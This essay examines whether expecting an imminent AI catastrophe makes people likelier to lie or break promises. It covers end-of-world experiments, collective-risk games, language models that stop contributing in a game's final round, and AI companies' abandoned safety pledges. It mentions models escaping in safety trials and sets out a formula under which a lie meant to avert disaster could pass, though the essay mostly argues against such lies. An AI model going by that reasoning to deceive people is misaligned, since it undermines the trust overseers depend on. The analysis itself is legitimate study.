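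Of the 23 followers in the analysis, 22 preferred $5 now to any sum offered in four weeks, including $500. The other would wait for $200 or more. Among the 29 Adventists, the typical participant would wait for $7. At that discount rate, someone certain that life would go on should value $500 in four weeks at about $357 today. A person who still prefers $5 must see no more than a 1.4 percent chance that the later money will be of any use. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the followers were at least 98.6 percent sure of the prophecy.

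The followers had clearly stopped investing. Several told the experimenters that the date had led them to make major decisions like those reported in the press, such as spending their savings or closing a business. But the experiment gave them no chance to cheat anyone, so it cannot show whether they would have. Some members of both churches refused to take part because it seemed too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath. This suggests that Camping's followers still kept to their rules even though they expected the end in less than two weeks.

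Camping's followers had a reason for this that few people worried about AI share. They expected God to judge them, so they believed their past conduct would matter most at the end, whereas the last-period argument assumes the opposite.

They were also far more certain than most people who expect an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent a year faces, by their own estimate, a risk of only about 1.7 percent over four weeks. If that person were otherwise like the typical Adventist, they would ask for $7.12 instead of $7. Such beliefs would affect decisions with long delays, such as whether to pay into a pension, and a person could stop paying into one without becoming less honest.

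When nothing happened on May 21, members of an online forum devoted to the prophecy began to propose new dates. Two hours after the expected start, the forum's moderator suggested that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that hour passed too, another member pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until Camping announced on May 23 that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Followers who had spent their savings had to manage without them, and anyone who had cheated a business partner because they expected the world to end would still have had to deal with that partner.

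### Who expects the end, and what they support

Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime. The survey also asked whether humans or a divine power would cause the end, how much influence the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each respondent then read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated artificial intelligence, and said how far they would go to deal with it.

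People who thought the end was close saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, such as imposing martial law or devoting a huge part of the national budget to the problem. Those who expected a divine power to cause the end were less willing to support such measures. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but were also more willing to support extreme action, which Billet's team found puzzling.

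These are survey correlations, so the beliefs may not have caused the attitudes, although the patterns remained after Billet's team accounted for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. The team did not ask whether people would lie or break promises. People can support martial law openly and in good faith, without betraying anyone in particular, but doing so means setting aside ordinary limits on what a government may do. The people most willing to accept that wanted to stop the catastrophe, not to enjoy their last days at others' expense.

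## When the aim is to prevent the catastrophe

The games described so far end at a time that the players cannot change. The researcher who testifies about AI hopes to change it but cannot do so alone. A law on safety tests needs votes, inspectors and companies that comply. The researcher therefore needs other people's cooperation in the last years before the expected catastrophe, when the last-period argument predicts that cooperation will fail.

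### The collective-risk game

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game about averting a disaster together, with climate change in mind. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account, and all of them see what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. Otherwise, they risk losing it all. The experimenters set that risk at 90, 50 or 10 percent and told the players in advance. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 percent version, the money in the joint account was meant to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

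If the players split the target equally, each gives €20. The table shows what a player can expect to take home if everyone gives €20 and if nobody gives anything.

| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

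At a risk of 10 percent, reaching the target cost more than it was worth, so the groups that missed it made no mistake. At 90 percent, players in a successful group could expect five times as much money as players who gave nothing, but half of the groups still missed the target.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) that when the risk is above 50 percent, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the group collects exactly €120. In the other, nobody gives anything, because a single player's €40 could not save the group. A player at 90 percent risk choosing between giving €20 and giving nothing should give if there is at least an 11 percent chance that the other five will do their share, so giving requires little trust. Some players may have held back because they hoped others would make up the difference.

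Unlike the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, the last round of this game can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Suppose that every player has given €18, so that the account holds €108 with one round to go. If all six give another €2, each goes home with €20. If one of them keeps the €2, the group misses the target, and that player has a 10 percent chance of keeping €22, for an expected payoff of €2.20. Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected payoff by €17.80. Backward induction gives selfish players no reason to abandon a group that is on course, even though everyone knows which round is the last.

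This changes the fourth step of the researcher's argument, which assumed that the catastrophe will come whatever the decision-maker does. If people can still prevent it by working together, a late betrayal may do more damage than an early one, because less time remains to make up for it.

### Uncertain targets and deadlines

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to raise, but nobody knows how much safety research or regulation would prevent an AI catastrophe. Experiments suggest that this kind of uncertainty greatly reduces cooperation.

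In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a version of the game in which groups that missed the target lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120. Others knew only that the computer would draw it from between $0 and $240 at the end. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the target and a 42 percent chance when they didn't.

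A small calculation shows why. Suppose the target is unknown and each player plans to give $10 in total. If one player gives $2 more, the chance of reaching the target rises by less than one percentage point. On average, the other five gain about 22 cents each, or $1.13 together, while the giver loses 44 cents. Each player gains when others give more but loses by giving more alone, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) reached the same conclusion from theory and experiment. They found that fear of a known threshold makes joint action almost certain, but uncertainty about its location makes cooperation collapse.

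Uncertainty also affected whether people kept their word. Hurlstone's players twice made non-binding announcements of how much they would give. When the target was known, groups gave about what they had pledged. When it was unknown, they pledged less than they had proposed as a group, and then gave less than they had pledged. In other groups, the experimenters narrowed the range halfway through the game. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of success to 61 percent and brought contributions back into line with pledges. With only ten groups in each condition, the gain in success could be due to chance.

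Accurate information about the danger can thus be very valuable, which gives the researcher a practical reason to report 4 trials out of 50. But the players in these experiments could believe what the experimenters told them about the target, while a legislature has to decide whether to believe the researcher.

Uncertainty about the deadline has more mixed effects. Dal Bó found that players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they did not know which round would be the last. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested uncertain deadlines in the collective-risk game at 90 percent risk. Some groups played exactly ten rounds. For others, the game could end after any round from the eighth onwards, or from the sixth onwards, with the odds chosen so that every version lasted ten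 rounds on average. People gave more in the early rounds when the deadline was less certain. About two thirds of the groups with a fixed deadline reached the target. That rate changed little when the game could end from the eighth round, but it fell when the game could end from the sixth.

When the deadline was uncertain, players in successful groups tended to give more after the others had given more. Players in failing groups did this less. Such reciprocity depends on people being able to see what others have done, or believing their accounts of it. It also has to start in time. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) presents a model in which players who hold back at first can sustain cooperation if they step in once they see that the risk is high and the group is falling short. If they wait too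 long, cooperation can collapse.

### Language models that stop paying at the end

Huynh and colleagues had five language models play the game in groups of six, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty. When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models gave close to an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Most of them did so even at zero risk, where contributing protects nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that gave nothing at zero risk.

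Copies of Qwen3-235B gave 2 units round after round, but almost all of them gave nothing in the tenth. Their groups reached the target in 2 percent of games, although every group would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous move. The model stopped as often when its contribution was needed as when it was not. Huynh and colleagues conclude that it was responding to the round number rather than the state of the account. This looks like the last-period effect carried over into a game where it makes no sense, though the experiment recorded only choices and cannot show why the model made them.

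A single player of this kind can make a group fail if the others leave no margin. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target by giving exactly enough. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Groups of Grok 4.20 players gave far more than necessary, so they could absorb the shortfall, but they wasted most of their money.

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether giving an equal share or giving nothing would earn more. Three of them (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually gave the right answer for the level of risk, but contributed the same amount whatever the risk. They seem to cooperate by default, without recalculating as the stakes change. Such a default holds up well against endgame reasoning, but it is poor evidence that the model understands what its cooperation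 is for.

### A test for a lie told to avert disaster

The players so far could only give or withhold money, whereas the researcher is considering a lie that might help prevent the catastrophe. The lie's direct effect on the danger can be compared with the damage it would do if people found out.

Suppose that the lie raises humanity's chance of survival by a if it stays hidden, and lowers it by b if someone exposes it. Exposure could do harm by discrediting the bill, the researcher's colleagues and later warnings that are true. If the chance of exposure is q, the expected change in the chance of survival is

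(1 − q)a − qb.

This is negative once q is greater than a/(a + b). With a gain of 1 percentage point and a loss of 3, the lie does more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. If the loss from exposure is 9 points instead, the threshold is 10 percent.

Exposure matters only if it comes before the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that other scientists will expose the researcher, and that doing so would take two years. At a yearly hazard of 20 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that the catastrophe has not happened by then, so the chance of timely exposure is 32 percent and the lie fails the test. At a yearly hazard of 50 percent, the chance of timely exposure falls to 12.5 percent and the lie passes. Expecting catastrophe soon can therefore make deception look better even to someone who cares only about people's survival and not about their own career.

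A lie can easily pass this test by mistake if its gain, a, is measured against saying nothing instead of against telling the truth. If honest testimony would have added 0.4 points, the lie's gain relative to the truth is only 0.6 points and its loss is 3.4, so the limit drops from 25 percent to 15 percent.

Other people may be making the same calculation. If ten researchers each tell a lie with a 10 percent chance of exposure, each lie passes the test on its own. But if the exposures are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one lie comes out, and the public may then stop believing all ten researchers. Each researcher should therefore use 65 percent as the risk when deciding whether to lie.

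Naive consequentialism judges an act by its direct expected results and ignores its effects on trust, other people's behaviour and one's own judgment. This amounts to leaving b out of the formula, so any lie with a positive a looks justified. Someone who includes b still has to estimate it, and a person who badly wants the bill to pass is not well placed to do so.

Success would also change the liar's private interests by lengthening the short horizon that made the lie seem to carry little risk. In the earlier example of partners who deal once a year, a good reputation was worth 8 points at a hazard of 20 percent. If the lie helped to halve the hazard, the same reputation would be worth 18. The liar would then have more time in which to be found out and more to lose if that happened.

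### Death with dignity

On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, published a question-and-answer essay that discussed lying in a doomed world. Despite the date, most of it was clearly serious. He argued that humanity would not solve the problem of AI safety in time, and proposed that people working on it should aim to help humanity "die with dignity".

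Yudkowsky defined dignity as an improvement in the odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts about as much as raising it from 20 to 33 percent, because both double the odds. People who follow his advice keep trying to prevent the catastrophe but no longer expect to succeed.

One of the imagined questioners asks whether it would be clever to lie about how much hope there is, in order to keep people calm and collect resources from supporters. The researcher's lie instead makes the danger look greater, but most of Yudkowsky's answer applies to both. He replies that if good people were liars, nobody could learn anything from what they say, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He expects any chance of survival to come as a surprise, such as an unforeseen technical opening, which people will have to act on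 together at short notice. Those who had spent years deceiving everyone would then have to undo the deception quickly, and would have no good answer when asked why anyone should believe them now.

Yudkowsky's other argument is that plans that break ordinary ethical rules to save the world do not save it, so there is little sense in giving up one's principles for them. Their inventors tend to dismiss objections on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise, and so lose criticism that might have shown them the flaw. A person who assumes one convenient thing because all is lost without it will also soon assume another. Five such assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, are all true only about 3 percent of the time.

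Experiments and models offer some support for the claim about coordination. Cox and Stoddard studied groups of three who could each contribute to a shared project without knowing whether its return was high or low. Each player received a private hint and could send messages to the others. Players gained when others contributed more, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Their messages were still mostly truthful and influenced how much players contributed. When Cox and Stoddard strengthened the incentive to exaggerate, players told the truth less often, and the group gained less from communicating.

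Listeners may discount a warning even if the speaker means well. In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) model an expert who cares about everyone's welfare and warns a group of polluters about damage they cannot check for themselves. The expert wants each polluter to cut back more than that polluter would choose to, and so has a reason to overstate the damage. Polluters who realise this will discount even an accurate warning. Colo and Pommey suggest that such strategic problems may help explain why years of scientific reports have not made people more alarmed about the climate. AI researchers who want stricter rules are in much the same position as the expert, and each exaggeration that comes to light confirms their listeners' suspicions.

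Speech may do more good by encouraging people who are already willing to cooperate than by persuading the doubtful. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. This did not sway the committed free riders, but it helped willing players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, and outcomes improved.

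### What an emergency justifies

People who expect a catastrophe often call it an emergency, and in an emergency people suspend ordinary rules. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asked when this makes sense. She writes mainly about exhaustion among people who work on AI risk, but her reasoning also applies to honesty.

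The answer depends first on how much time there is. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may do well to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping as usual. Going without sleep, running up debts and calling in favours from friends all give a person more to work with now and less later, so they help only if the work is finished before the shortfall begins.

Whether to sacrifice general abilities for one particular plan also depends on how well people understand the remedy. A family that will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage knows what to do, and a parent may sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours to earn the money. If nobody knows what would solve the problem, the sacrifice is a poor trade even when time is short, because general abilities are more likely than the plan to turn out useful.

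Salamon thought AI risk came out badly on the second count. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty, but she based her conclusion more on how little anyone knew about the remedy. She therefore wanted people to build resources that would help in many situations. Her list begins with "accurate trust in one another's words", followed by integrity, which she says includes the ability to tell the truth in the face of pain and fear.

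Lying, like skipping sleep, can help now and cause problems later, but trust takes longer to recover than a tired person does, and other people decide whether it recovers at all. Whether the tests in the researcher's bill would prevent a takeover depends on who designs them, whether companies cooperate and what the next generation of models can do. By lying, the researcher would give up trust, which is useful under almost any plan, for one plan that may not work.

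Treating a long danger as a short emergency may also change the members of a community. *Consider chilling out in 2028* argues that frightening everyone into action makes sense in a burning house, but in a house that sinks into quicksand over decades, it only leaves people exhausted as well as trapped. Its author, who has long belonged to the community around AI risk, blames the strategy of scaring people for a good deal of Machiavellian behaviour there, including deceit about the real purpose of projects. The essay gives no names or details, so this claim rests on the author's testimony alone.

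### The lie that might work

Such a lie can still succeed. Suppose an engineer learns that a dam will burst within the hour. The villagers below have sat through false alarms and will not move for a prediction, so the engineer tells them that the dam has already burst, and they run and survive. The gain was enormous, the remedy was obvious, and nobody discovered the lie until the villagers had escaped. The lie easily passes the a/(a + b) test and satisfies both of Salamon's conditions.

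An AI emergency could resemble the dam, in that a single false statement might persuade a company to halt a training run that would otherwise end in disaster. Yudkowsky thinks such schemes do not work in real life, but he supports this empirical claim with experience and judgment rather than data. Data would be hard to collect because historians can study only the lies that were discovered. Lies that worked and stayed hidden are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make deception seem less successful than it is.

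Yudkowsky's argument also restrains some people less than others. He says he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that no such option exists. Someone with the same principles who was more hopeful about a particular scheme could go ahead with it. Yudkowsky claims only to be "relatively" safe to be around while the world is ending, and warns readers not to take even that as a promise. Anyone who wants a firmer guarantee needs a reason for honesty that does not depend on whether a scheme is likely to work.

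Hong and Zhao (2014) also offer some formal support for helpful exaggeration. In *Information manipulation and climate agreements*, they ask why news media and some environmental groups overstate the damage from climate change. In their model, the exaggeration leads more countries to join a climate treaty, which eventually leaves the world better off. But this holds only once a particular exaggeration has been made and believed. Judged in advance, a general practice of exaggerating could raise or lower participation and welfare. One likely reason is that countries that know about the practice will discount what they hear, even when the damage really is severe.

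The reply therefore refutes the claim that lying can never help, but it does little to justify lying in the researcher's case. The engineer needed the villagers to make one irreversible decision, which did not depend on whether they still trusted the engineer an hour later. Legislators, by contrast, can repeal a law, and officials will want the researcher's advice when they write the tests. Companies that object to the bill have a strong motive to examine the evidence for it and the money to hire people to do so. Under these conditions, it would be hard to defend an estimate that the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. Most political lies about AI would face similar conditions.

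### When a short horizon favours candour

Concern for reputation keeps people honest only where others reward honesty. In many organisations, a career depends at least as much on not embarrassing the employer, staying on good terms with funders and not sounding like a crank. Someone who expects the world to end soon has less to gain from protecting their career in these ways.

Suppose the researcher works for an AI company and has found a real flaw in its safety tests. Speaking out would mean losing 2 points a year in pay, invitations and goodwill, and the researcher values getting the truth out at 10 points. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the expected total loss is 38 points, and a researcher who weighs it this way will keep quiet. At 20 percent it is 8 points, and the researcher will speak. The same figures made a lie more tempting earlier. When people expect a short future, their careers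 have less influence on what they say, and whether they become more or less truthful depends on what those careers rewarded.

Yudkowsky explains his bluntness by saying that he had tried for some time not to panic people, and it had not helped. He reasoned that if everyone was going to die anyway, he might as well speak plainly first.

Expecting catastrophe soon can also discourage people from speaking out. An employee who thinks the company will make the decisive choices within a year may want above all to be present for them, and may keep silent to avoid losing access. The sooner the employee expects those choices, the more it matters to them to keep that access now.

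Listeners should not read too much into a speaker's decision to give up a career to issue a warning. That sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity when the speaker has thirty years of work ahead. Someone who expects the career to be worthless in three years gives up less. The decision still shows that the speaker believes the forecast, and the public often doubts that they do.

### When the forecast is wrong

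Someone who lies because of a forecast is betting that the crisis will come before the lie is exposed. Suppose that the researcher's exaggeration will certainly be exposed after three years. If the crisis arrives before then, the lie raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. If it arrives later, the public will already know that the researcher lied, and the chance of survival will be 3 percentage points lower. The researcher would have to be more than 75 percent sure that the crisis will come within three years for the lie to do more good than harm. Christiano put the chance of a takeover in that time at only about 50 percent, even assuming that the companies fail to act.

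The loss would come at a bad time. If powerful AI takes ten years instead of three, the danger will be greatest when people remember the earlier alarm as a mistake. The researcher would then most need people to listen, and so would colleagues who never exaggerated.

Honest warnings can also fail to come true, but forecasters lose less credibility if they state their uncertainty than if they exaggerate the risk. One forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe this year at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. These forecasts give a quiet year probabilities of 99 and 90 percent, so if the year passes quietly, a listener should cut the odds in favour of the second forecaster by about 9 percent. If the second forecaster had believed 10 percent but announced 90 to get attention, the listener should cut the odds by about 90 percent instead.

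A quiet year may also mean that the warning worked. *Consider chilling out in 2028* points out that a widely read prediction can affect the events it predicts, so if no catastrophe happens, supporters can say they prevented it and critics can say it was never going to happen. To judge between these claims, outsiders would need to know what the forecasters said at the time, how sure they claimed to be and which measures they expected to make a difference. If the researcher reported 4 escapes in 50 trials and later tests under the new law found fewer, that would be some evidence that the law had helped. Nobody could make that comparison if the researcher had instead told the committee that the model "routinely" escaped.

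## The record of AI safety researchers, companies and campaigners

If the last-period argument applies to real people, those in AI safety who expect a catastrophe soon will probably deceive others and break promises more often than similar people who do not. Critics have accused researchers, companies and campaigners of both, sometimes with good evidence. It is hard to tell from most of these cases whether expecting a catastrophe soon affected how people behaved.

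### What would count as evidence

A case supports the argument only if someone deceived others or broke a promise, expected catastrophe soon at the time, and would probably have behaved better if they had expected a long future. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because people deceive others and break promises for many other reasons.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
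| Short timelines | Breaches become more common as forecasts shorten, and people who expect AI later keep similar promises |
| Money | Breaches bring in revenue or investment, whatever the people involved expect from AI |
| Competition | Rivals abandon similar promises at about the same time |
| Ideology | People deceive outsiders for the cause, even when they think the danger is decades away |
| Personality | The same people deceived others before they ever worried about AI |

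Even a clear breach by someone with short timelines is, on its own, weak evidence for the last-period effect. Suppose 30 percent of companies would break a certain kind of promise whatever they expected from AI, and the effect, if real, raises this to 45 percent among companies with short timelines. One broken promise by such a company then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 1.5, so an observer who gave it a 20 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 27 percent.

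Someone with short timelines may break a promise because they expect to escape the consequences, or because they think preventing the catastrophe justifies it. Only the first motive is a last-period effect. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive someone had without private messages or testimony.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss it. In late 2025 he wrote there that he did not think the AI safety community had much integrity or honour. Another user asked him to compare it with nine other groups, including AI companies, political parties, university departments, startups, religions and the US military. Habryka's best guess was that people in AI safety were more likely to actively deceive someone dealing with them than members of almost any of the other groups. He thought only the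 AI companies and the US military called for more suspicion.

He blamed naive consequentialism and intense group beliefs, combined with unusual competence. He argued that members of religions and political parties rarely plan in detail how to change what other people believe, though these groups may make more false claims. He thought that people in AI safety did such planning routinely, and that their shared belief in the cause let them put more of their ability into it.

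One user replied that in ten years in the community they had never seen such planning. Their organisation, which explains AI risk to policymakers, tested its explanations on volunteers and revised whatever confused them, but its staff also committed to saying what they believed, including what they were unsure of. Habryka answered that the testing was roughly what he had in mind, and that most people drop the commitment to frankness. He suggested that the user had been around honest people, and had defined the community too narrowly by leaving out the AI companies, which he estimated employ about half of it.

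Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the staff and founders of OpenAI and Anthropic count as members of the AI safety community. If they do, every complaint against those companies is also a complaint against AI safety, but if they do not, Habryka has far fewer examples. His view also varied between organisations. Asked about the AI Futures Project, whose members hold some of the shortest timelines in the field, he said that it did very little of what he was describing, though somewhat more as it turned to policy.

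That exception fits poorly with the last-period argument, and so does Habryka's explanation, which does not mention timelines. A naive consequentialist may lie for a cause whether the deadline is three years away or fifty. Another user thought Habryka underrated self-deception, in which people come to believe a claim because it would be useful for others to believe it. Habryka agreed that this was common, but thought it was common everywhere and that deliberate planning set AI safety apart.

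### Whether FTX is representative

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was the example that came up most often. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to AI safety and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

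The case fits naive consequentialism well. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much good they do overall, and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit that view. But Bankman-Fried told a journalist after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been for show, which suggests that his personality explains his conduct instead.

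Expecting AI soon does not explain the FTX fraud well. In September 2022 the staff of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation, published an estimate that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual work, had a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2043. At that rate, about 1 percent a year, even the 21-point deception in the earlier model would benefit the deceiver only if it stayed hidden for about ten years, and FTX existed for three and a half. Bankman-Fried may have privately expected AI sooner than his staff did, but the case against him did not depend on that.

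Habryka had cited FTX and Leverage, a research group from the same social circle. One commenter objected that both were extreme cases and could not show that deception was routine. Habryka conceded that he had not established how representative they were. He also gave milder examples, saying that many people started projects on dubious premises to appeal to FTX while it was handing out large sums, and that he saw something similar around Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder. People who shape their work to please a rich donor have an obvious financial motive, whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

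All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people with different friends and different ideas of what counts as deception. There appears to be no survey that measures how often AI safety actors deceive others or compares those with short and long timelines. The closest is a survey of people in effective altruism, run by the research group Rethink Priorities after FTX collapsed, in which nearly a third said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. This shows how much damage one fraud did to people who had no part in it, but not how many leaders deserved to lose that trust. A useful survey would first ask people for their timelines, then ask their colleagues, without naming anyone, how often those people had kept their word.

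### Testimony about urgency

Some testimony links bad treatment of others directly to a belief that time is short. In the comments on her 2022 essay on emergencies, Anna Salamon wrote that she had sometimes heard people use the claim that AI risk was an emergency to justify leaving others in poor working conditions that managers could have spent time improving. She also suspected that some people let newcomers expect a supportive community that did not exist, because they wanted particular work done quickly and were thinking only about the short term.

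This fits the last-period argument better than anything in the FTX case, since a manager who expects to need the same staff in ten years has more reason to look after them. But Salamon named nobody and said that the second claim was hard to check. Managers in ordinary startups also overwork people and promise them that the company will be like a family. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing AI safety organisations with other young organisations that are just as short of money and staff.

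### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Company promises are easier to examine because the companies published them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI said in the same announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so it made the promise with short timelines in mind.

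In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Former staff told Fortune that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

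The wording left some room for argument, because OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years and could in principle have caught up by July 2027. But it is hard to see how it could have done so once the team it had promised the computing power to no longer existed.

This is probably the clearest of the companies' broken promises, yet a belief in short timelines should have made OpenAI more eager to keep it, because research on controlling superintelligence is urgent if it may arrive within a few years. A company that was counting on an early end to escape the consequences would also need the breach to stay hidden until then, and this one became public within ten months. Competition and money explain the breach better. Computing power was scarce, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and any chip the team used could not serve customers or train the next model.

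### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's leaders also expect powerful AI soon. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that it could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, according to a company profile by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies' safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what other companies did.

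The headline in TBPN Digest (2026) cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation as the company's reasons. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes the company's argument that pausing while "less careful actors plowed ahead" could make the world less safe. It also notes that the change followed negotiations with the Pentagon, although the timing alone does not show that the negotiations caused the change.

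The promise had always been conditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A revised version in October 2024 added that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had already created a similar danger without such safeguards. Anyone who read the policy closely could have foreseen how Anthropic might justify abandoning the pause. People who had joined, funded or defended the company because of the headline promise still had reason to feel let down.

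In prisoner's dilemma terms, Anthropic stopped promising to cooperate with rivals that it expected to defect, which can be sensible in the first round as well as the last. Short timelines make the argument more pressing. A company that paused for a year could catch up if dangerous AI were thirty years away, but if it paused just before the decisive systems arrived, it could lose all its influence over them. But this reason to keep racing does not depend on escaping punishment for a broken promise.

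A comparison with companies that hold other views also suggests that competition better explains why companies abandon their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for much of that time, thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry. If companies with such different expectations give up similar promises at about the same time, their expectations are probably not the main cause.

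Anthropic also announced its change, whereas a short horizon makes hidden breaches most tempting. A company that planned to exploit an early end would gain more by leaving the promise in place and secretly training past the limit. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did this, though outsiders would have had trouble detecting it.

Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though no public promise obliged it to. Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026, that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The original promise concerned training, which a company can continue while it withholds a model from the public. The decision is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety or its reputation.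 It came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when it had many new shareholders to reassure and many critics to answer.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses safety as a brand to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

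The signatories disagree about almost everything else. They include Roman Yampolskiy and Geoffrey Irving, who both put the risk of human extinction very high, the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic of such fears, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned about companies that come to believe their dominance would make everyone better off. Hendrycks is accusing such companies of ideology and ambition, and a company could hold that belief even if it expected AI to take fifty years.

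The charge of racing is the best supported, because Anthropic's own leaders describe the danger and keep building. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that the company understood the stakes but was "locked in a race", and that its people believed nobody else would act responsibly (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). This account attributes the racing to competition and to people's flattering view of themselves. Neither motive requires anyone to think that the future is too short for a bad reputation to matter.

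The word "quietly" is harder to defend, at least for the February change, which news outlets reported within a day or so along with the company's reasons. The signatories may have had other changes in mind, but a campaign that accuses a company of misleading the public should word its own claims carefully.

After someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its proposals in legislative form. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) rejected this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants. Companies in every industry try to shape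 the laws that will bind them, so ordinary commercial interest explains the episode at least as well as an expectation of imminent catastrophe does.

Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter. Buyers paid that price for profits they expected over many years. A company in that position can lose an enormous amount of money if people stop trusting it. This gives it a strong reason to protect its reputation, whatever its founders think about 2028, but can also tempt it to hide bad news.

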